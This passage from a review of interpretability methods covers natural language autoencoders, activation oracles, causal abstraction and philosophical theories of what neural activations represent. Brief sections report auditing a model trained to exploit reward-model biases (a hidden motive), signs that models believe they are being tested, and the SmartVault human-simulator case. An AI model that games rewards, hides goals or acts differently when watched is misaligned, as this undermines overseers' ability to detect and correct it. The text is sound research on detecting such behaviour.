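The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description of the rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring at several neighboring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as rebuilding improved. These checks cover only claims about the text, and there is no similar way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

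### The target's knowledge or the reader's

Suppose an activation in the target model represents only Paris, and the reader model describes it as "the capital of France". The reader's own weights also store this fact, so the description doesn't show that the activation contained it. This is a serious problem for readers that start as copies of the target, because their weights store nearly all the facts that the target's weights do.

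The tests with secret words and invented people reduce the problem, because the oracles had never learned those facts. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control for text inversion. Three copies of a model, each with a different secret word, processed the same user message, and a verbalizer trained on the original model described their activations. It named the correct secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions. The text was identical and the verbalizer had not learned which copy had which word, so the differences in its descriptions must have come from the activations.

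Anthropic's best-known test lacks this control. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and then learned to exploit those biases. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors without access to the training data discovered this motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned about the biases. This makes the result weaker evidence about what the activations represented, though it may not matter to an auditor, since the target has that knowledge too.

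Similar doubts apply to claims that a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this belief on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Some descriptions named the benchmark. The target may have recognized the benchmark, or the verbalizer may have recognized it from an activation that represented only the coding problem.

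When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, signs of the belief became less common or stayed about the same, which would happen under either explanation. When they pushed the target's activations towards or away from "this is a test", the descriptions changed accordingly. This shows that the verbalizer responds to the activations, but not that unaltered activations contain the belief. The method also misses cases. In one safety test, the target openly stated its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it.

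An activation reader's description can be right and still add nothing that isn't clear from the text of the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their main measures. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore looked for things that Qwen3-8B couldn't report well from the text, such as a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text.

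This is good evidence that descriptions can reveal something a model doesn't report, although the verbalizer may have drawn some of the conclusions itself from clues in the activations. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so researchers who can give the text to a stronger model may need the descriptions less.

### What a low rebuilding error leaves open

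No rebuilding score can show that the words in a description have their ordinary meanings, as Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves. Call the verbalizer *V* and the reconstructor *R*. Suppose we change *V* so that it writes "Greg lives in Japan" wherever it used to write "Greg lives in Italy", and the reverse. We also give *R* an extra first step that swaps the sentences back. If *σ* is the swap and *σ*⁻¹ undoes it, then

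*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)).

Every rebuilt activation is the same as before, and so is the score. But anyone who reads the descriptions now gets Greg's country wrong.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps, and starting from ordinary English makes them less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. A private use of particular English words would probably not survive translation. Denamganaï also tested the reconstructor from one NLA on descriptions from another. For descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B, it did as well as the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better on some tests, which suggests that this pair had developed some private usage.

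Denamganaï cites direct evidence that an NLA can rebuild activations well but describe them badly. Zhang and Turner deliberately started one off with implausible claims. It explained 68 percent of the variance, almost as much as the 70 percent of a standard NLA, but judges found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the standard one. A low rebuilding error therefore shows that the text carries information the reconstructor can use, but not that the text means what it seems to.

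A plain-English description can also be false and still score well. Suppose a conversation about trademarks has the activation (10, 1), a similar one about copyright has (10, −1), and the average activation is (0, 0). If the verbalizer wrongly writes "copyright" for the trademark conversation, the reconstructor produces (10, −1). The squared error is 4, compared with 101 for producing the average, so the wrong description scores 1 − 4/101, or about 0.96.

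Denamganaï tested whether descriptions rule out such near misses. A language model wrote a true account of part of a conversation, then made eight false versions by changing one or two claims in each. Another model had to pick out the true account. Its score was scaled so that 0 is the result with an unrelated description and 100 is perfect. It scored 12 with the NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations, about 25 with those of Gemma's, and 92 to 100 with the conversation itself. With an activation oracle's answers to one general question, it scored 19. The descriptions worked much better for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from, so they captured the subject but lost most of the details that made an account true or false.

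Some facts can't be determined from the conversation, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that neither longer training nor activations from more layers improved the result. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, but Denamganaï's probe suggests that the activations did contain this information in the two models it covered, and that the descriptions omitted it.

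Reducing the rebuilding error further won't necessarily improve the descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every measure improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, rebuilding kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Rewarding true claims about the text in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

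### Phrases with fixed directions

An NLA's two models train together, so they can adapt to each other's mistakes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes Oracle Lens, a method that limits this by freezing the reconstructor first.

The researchers first give each word on a list a direction in the target's activations. For each word, Claude writes short passages that would naturally continue with it. The researchers average the target's activations at the ends of these passages, subtract the average for all the other words, and adjust for how much activations normally vary in each direction. They then train a reconstructor to produce similar directions for whole phrases.

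Once the reconstructor is frozen, another model, the oracle, is trained to propose phrases for a given activation. The reconstructor turns each phrase into a direction, and a weighted sum of these directions, with no negative weights, has to match the activation as closely as possible. Freezing the reconstructor prevents the two models from developing new meanings for phrases together.

Oracle Lens produced the phrase "delete keys while iterating" when applied to Claude Haiku 4.5 just before a faulty function returned its result. The phrase identifies the fault, whereas the model's own continuation was only "return d". At most positions, however, the phrases were predictions of upcoming text. The method explained 31 percent of the variance on a differently scaled measure. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may extract only information that is ready to be output as words, while an NLA is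 meant to reconstruct everything. They expect it to produce fewer made-up details than an NLA but did not measure this.

Their simpler method, the Jacobian lens, lists single tokens that an activation tends to make the model produce. They used it to reexamine the case in which Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. At the layer where they had applied the NLA, the list contained nothing specifically Russian before "vodka", although the NLA's descriptions already included Russian by then. The faulty training data makes the NLA's account plausible, and a model may represent something about a user without being likely to mention it. Still, a researcher using only the Jacobian lens would have reached a different conclusion about what the model represented than one using only the NLA.

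### English for an unknown code

These readers come closer than binding probes to an open-ended thought log, because nobody has to list the possible entries beforehand. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) suggests how much this matters, because its method had more trouble finding the right phrase than recognizing it. The method proposes phrases and scores each one against an activation. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked among the top ten in 80 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model and version of the method. When the method had to come up with the phrase itself, the figure was 23 to 62 percent.

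But a correct description in English doesn't reveal how the target network encodes the information. Suppose researchers trained an oracle to answer questions about Othello-GPT's activations, such as "Is the disc on E6 black?" It could learn to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, as the nonlinear probes probably did. The researchers would then get correct answers without discovering that the network represents discs as "mine" and "theirs". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer might make inferences beyond what an activation encodes, and that NLAs don't show how representations are arranged or combined.

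English also describes some internal states better than others. A belief that assigns probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 to three hidden states might become "probably in the first state", which is true but leaves out most of the belief. If a network used a concept people have no word for, the verbalizer would have to describe it using concepts they do have, and readers might not notice that anything was missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information may be in a form that a model can't put into words.

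A description may also leave unclear whether the target believes something or has only read it. For example, "Even numbers earn a reward" could describe either. An NLA's training starts with summaries that describe whatever would help predict the next words of a text, whether or not it is true. Neither the rebuilding score nor most of an activation oracle's training questions require the reader to distinguish what the target believes from what it has just read.

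## Whether one decoding can be shown to be the correct one

Two decoders can read the same activations equally well and still describe them in different terms. To choose between them, researchers usually change the activations and check whether the network responds as each decoding predicts. This is harder to pass than a test of reading alone, but a 2025 theorem shows that almost any decoding can pass it if the decoder's complexity is unlimited.

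### Matching a network to an algorithm

Suppose a network takes four objects as input. It should output "yes" if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this task checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and outputs "yes" if the two results are the same. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements such an algorithm.

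1. Researchers run the network on an input such as two circles and two stars. Both pairs match, so it answers "yes".
2. They run it on an input whose first pair doesn't match, and save the activations.
3. A map translates the activations from each run into new coordinates, some of which stand for "the first pair matches". The researchers replace those coordinates in the first run with the ones from the second run, translate the result back into activations, and let the network finish.
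4. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "no", because only the second pair now counts as matching.

The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Swapping the tags that linked Alice and Bob to their cities was a very similar test.

The map is necessary because a variable rarely has its own neurons in a trained network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the matching task in which no group of neurons corresponded to the algorithm's variables. Researchers found the variables after rotating the activation space. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

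### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens when researchers allow any reversible map. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
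- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one number per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a map under which every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. This result covers only swaps that insert values arising from other inputs or earlier swaps, which are the swaps researchers use in practice.

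The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value of each variable in the algorithm and write it to a separate coordinate. The spare number carries a record of the earlier variables forward. After a swap, the map converts the coordinates back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

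A made-up example shows how little the network has to do for the method to work. Each of the four objects is 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible inputs. The network reads the input as a binary number from 0 to 15 and looks up the answer in a list, so it never compares two objects. A researcher maps this number to four coordinates: whether the first two binary digits match, and the first, third and fourth digits. The input 0000 becomes (match, 0, 0, 0). Changing "match" to "no match" and translating back gives 0100, or 4. The list has "no" for 4, as the algorithm predicts, and the method works for every other input too.

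Another researcher could use a map that records whether the first and *third* digits match. With only 0s and 1s, comparing the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth gives the same answer for all 16 inputs, because both algorithms answer "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. So the second map also gets a perfect score. The two researchers would report different intermediate judgements, but the comparisons take place only in their maps.

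### Perfect scores from untrained models

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. The maps were small reversible neural networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names recur in their original order.

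With these maps, untrained models of every size, with random weights, matched the algorithm perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained model can't solve the task and so doesn't meet the fifth assumption. During training, the largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

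The complicated map must have supplied the ability that the untrained models lacked. In a further experiment, the score was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data, so the map had probably memorized how to handle particular names.

On the matching task, one candidate algorithm copied the first object into an intermediate variable, and its score stayed near 50 percent even with a complicated map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small. Geiger and colleagues cite this result as evidence that such maps are hard to learn, but the maps for the other algorithms scored well.

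### Rival sets of beliefs

Philosophers had found a similar freedom in interpreting people. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since the two always appear together. The linguist can't settle the matter by asking whether this is the same gavagai as before, because "same" also has to be translated, and it can be translated to fit either reading.

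Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Someone who calls a whale a fish may have a false belief about whales, or may use "fish" for anything that lives in the sea. Assuming that speakers are mostly rational and right rules out some interpretations, but may still leave several. David Lewis, who asked how all the physical facts about a person could reveal that person's beliefs, was more optimistic. He held that if two very different interpretations perfectly satisfied every known constraint, this would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints.

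*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies the problem to Chalmers's proposal for thought logging. If incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit an AI agent equally well, there may be no unique log, and a log's contents will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either justify stricter constraints or give up the view that an agent's attitudes are whichever ones best make sense of it.

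Access to a network's activations removes some of this freedom. An agent that always packs an umbrella might expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. If researchers find a state that seems to represent rain, they can change it and see whether the agent's weather forecasts change too. But they need a decoding to pick out that state, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that perfect control over a network's behavior doesn't by itself favor one decoding. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier proved that there is a similar freedom in probes trained only for consistency.

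Some differences between rival logs are harmless, such as when a disc in an Othello game is labeled "mine" in one log and "black" in the other. Differences about what the agent believes or wants are worrying.

### Horses and cows at night

If several readings fit a state, it is also hard to say when the state is wrong. The frog whose neural state could mean "fly" or "fly or bee" is an example of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, gives another, in which someone sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. Suppose an image network has a state that horses cause and that cows at night sometimes cause too. The network is sometimes mistaken if the state means "horse", but never if it means "horse or cow at night". A researcher who looked only at what activates the state might also decide that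 it has two unrelated meanings.

Geiger and colleagues find the same problem in causal abstraction. Suppose a network judges whether two objects match but treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. The original algorithm, whose variable means "the pair matches", fits this network almost perfectly, and the exception looks like an error. But an algorithm whose variable means "the pair matches, or it is this particular pair" fits exactly, and under it the network makes no error. Researchers who always chose the best-fitting algorithm would therefore never find a network misrepresenting anything. They sometimes have to prefer an algorithm that fits worse, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct the exception.

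Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem relied on one trigger of a concept depending on another. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) illustrate this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with a cleverly painted mule, which can trigger someone's concept of a zebra only because zebras do. Zebras would trigger it even if painted mules didn't. We could in principle test this on a network by retraining it so that horses no longer activate the state, then checking whether cows at night still do. In practice, retraining would probably change much else.

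The usual answer is that a network's internal state means whatever training selected it to detect. This is plausible for an image classifier rewarded for recognizing horses but less clear for a language model. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but right about how most people would finish the sentence. Initial training rewards predicting text, which favors judging the answer by what people would write. Many models are later trained on human ratings as well, and Williams argues that this feedback supports a different description of what they are doing.

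A reader commenting on the dialogue suggests looking at the network's predictions instead. If the state makes the network confident that a flashlight would reveal a horse, and the flashlight reveals a cow, the network was wrong. If the network gives brown fur and black-and-white spots equal chances, the state may mean "horse or cow at night". This is the most practical of the three answers, because researchers can change the state and watch the predictions. It works best when the predictions appear in the output, since otherwise researchers have to decode them too.

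### Restricting the decoder

The simplest way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to allow only simple maps. A linear map can't store a separate answer for every input, and the results from the trained and untrained Pythia models suggest that this limit helps. But the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, so it may have supplied some of the competence even with this limit.

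*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a representation, in which the linear maps can't make any vector longer. A decoder of this kind can't magnify a faint trace that the network ignores, whereas the ordinary probe did in the study of the Mess3 process.

However, any limit on the decoder is also a guess about how the network encodes information. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the vector. Researchers who allowed only linear decoders would have missed this code. With no limit on the decoder, nearly every decoding passes, but choosing a limit means assuming part of what the researchers wanted to discover. Sutter and colleagues, whose paper is named for this dilemma, know of no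 principled way to trade a decoder's accuracy against its complexity.

*Use and usability* (2026) considers building the limit into the definition of representation. On one version, a state represents only what a linear decoder can extract, and the best such decoder's mistakes may count as the network's own misrepresentations. The danger is that this version can attribute errors to the network that come from the researchers' choice of labels. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for black and white discs were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares, and most of those mistakes came from that choice. On this account, the network would badly misrepresent the board, although it almost never made an illegal move.

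Researchers can also test a decoding on new cases without assuming what form the code takes, as Sutter and colleagues did with unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues think such tests matter most for explanation. If a child passes the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, they should also pass it with arrows pointing up and down. The same reasoning applies to networks. In a 2025 study that Geiger and colleagues cite, Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find a network's intermediate variables, which helped predict how the network would handle variants of a task, such as the same price question in Turkish lira. A decoding that only stored the training examples would be unlikely to help with such predictions.

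### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions, each with a test, for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

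An ordinary probe tests whether the activations contain information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties keep their readings. If the model uses the information, its performance should then get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", for example, a model that has lost the subject's number should go from strongly preferring "is" to giving "is" and "are" about equal probability. If it switched to "was", the change would not be evidence that the model had been using number.

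Misrepresentation is the most distinctive condition. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher alters the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, changing as little else as possible. If BERT now rates the sentence as more grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. This test identifies specific errors, which a high probe score can't do.

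Whether the conditions are met still depends on the choice of decoder. A complicated decoder can pass tests of both information and use. To exclude such decoders, Harding counts only probes that could plausibly resemble how the rest of the network reads the activations, and suggests that these should be linear and as small as possible. Harding considers it an open problem which probes qualify. Researchers also can't check that an intervention leaves every other property unchanged. When two properties always occur together, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

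In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) rejects the condition about error. Someone who consistently holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will consistently get lost, so success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether it is correct. Yetman instead requires that the information help produce robust behavior related to the thing represented. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing factory, but the person using it does nothing related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

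Yetman's conditions are a sensible way to exclude irrelevant information, but they were not meant to define belief, which requires the possibility of error. The behavior of a walker using a map is related both to where the streets are and to where the mapmaker thought they were, so the conditions may not determine which of these the map represents.

### Matching the structure of the world

On structural theories, a set of states represents something partly because the relations among the states mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances between cities. Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would not be representing the asteroids. To represent something, a system must also exploit the correspondence, which Williams divides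 into two requirements. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the world.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found evidence relevant to the first requirement. When a language model named Poland's capital, some of its layers added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". The researchers added the same vector while the model processed other countries, and it moved "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". But the vector had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so this was at most part of the mechanism.

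The second requirement is harder to meet because language also mirrors the world. Researchers have found that activations for color words are arranged somewhat like the colors themselves. The model might be exploiting the structure of color, or only the similar structure in how people use color words.

Even a perfect structural match can fit more than one interpretation, so we also need to know what causes a representation or what effects it has. In the Mess3 process, the three hidden states behave alike apart from the tokens they favor. The triangle of beliefs therefore looks the same when rotated by 120 degrees, and we can't tell from its shape which corner stands for state A. We can label the corners only because token A moves the belief towards one of them.

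### Satisfying every theory at once

Goldstein and Levinstein try to avoid choosing between theories of representation by arguing that language models satisfy the main ones. They consider five conditions.

| Condition | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| States carry information about the world | Probes read the board from Othello-GPT |
| The states affect behavior | Changing the board state changes the predicted moves |
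| The states support ordinary patterns of reasoning | GPT-4 weighed an object's design and use much as people do in deciding whether to call it a mop |
| Their structure mirrors the world | Given examples of red shades with their numerical codes, GPT-3 could name blue shades from theirs |
| A selection process produced them | Training keeps weights that reduce errors |

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. Their case is strong against the view that the models represent nothing. But much of the evidence comes from different models, and the findings about mops and colors come from the models' answers rather than their activations, so the evidence doesn't show that any one state meets all five conditions. They also acknowledge that a system can meet the conditions to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet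 some of them.

Meeting all five conditions wouldn't settle what a state represents either, because the theories can assign different contents to the same state. For example, a state that leads a model to answer "Warsaw" might represent Poland's capital according to a structural theory, but the most likely next word according to a theory based on what training rewarded.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion about belief. They think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive, especially in games, but inconclusive.

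### When a useful decoding is enough

Perhaps researchers don't need a uniquely correct decoding. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable map exists, however contrived, because researchers can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such map gives a good explanation. Which map gives a good one depends on what we want to predict, including how the network will handle new inputs and further training.

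An engineer who can use a decoding to predict and correct a network's mistakes has little reason to ask whether a different decoding would work equally well. But a decoding that lets us control a network can still be wrong about where the network represents something. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network matches an algorithm exactly under interventions, this doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable. To establish that, researchers must also show that separate parts of the network correspond to separate variables.

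Usefulness is also hard to judge when nobody can check the important cases. In the SmartVault example, the direct translator and the human simulator are equally useful until a thief fools the camera.
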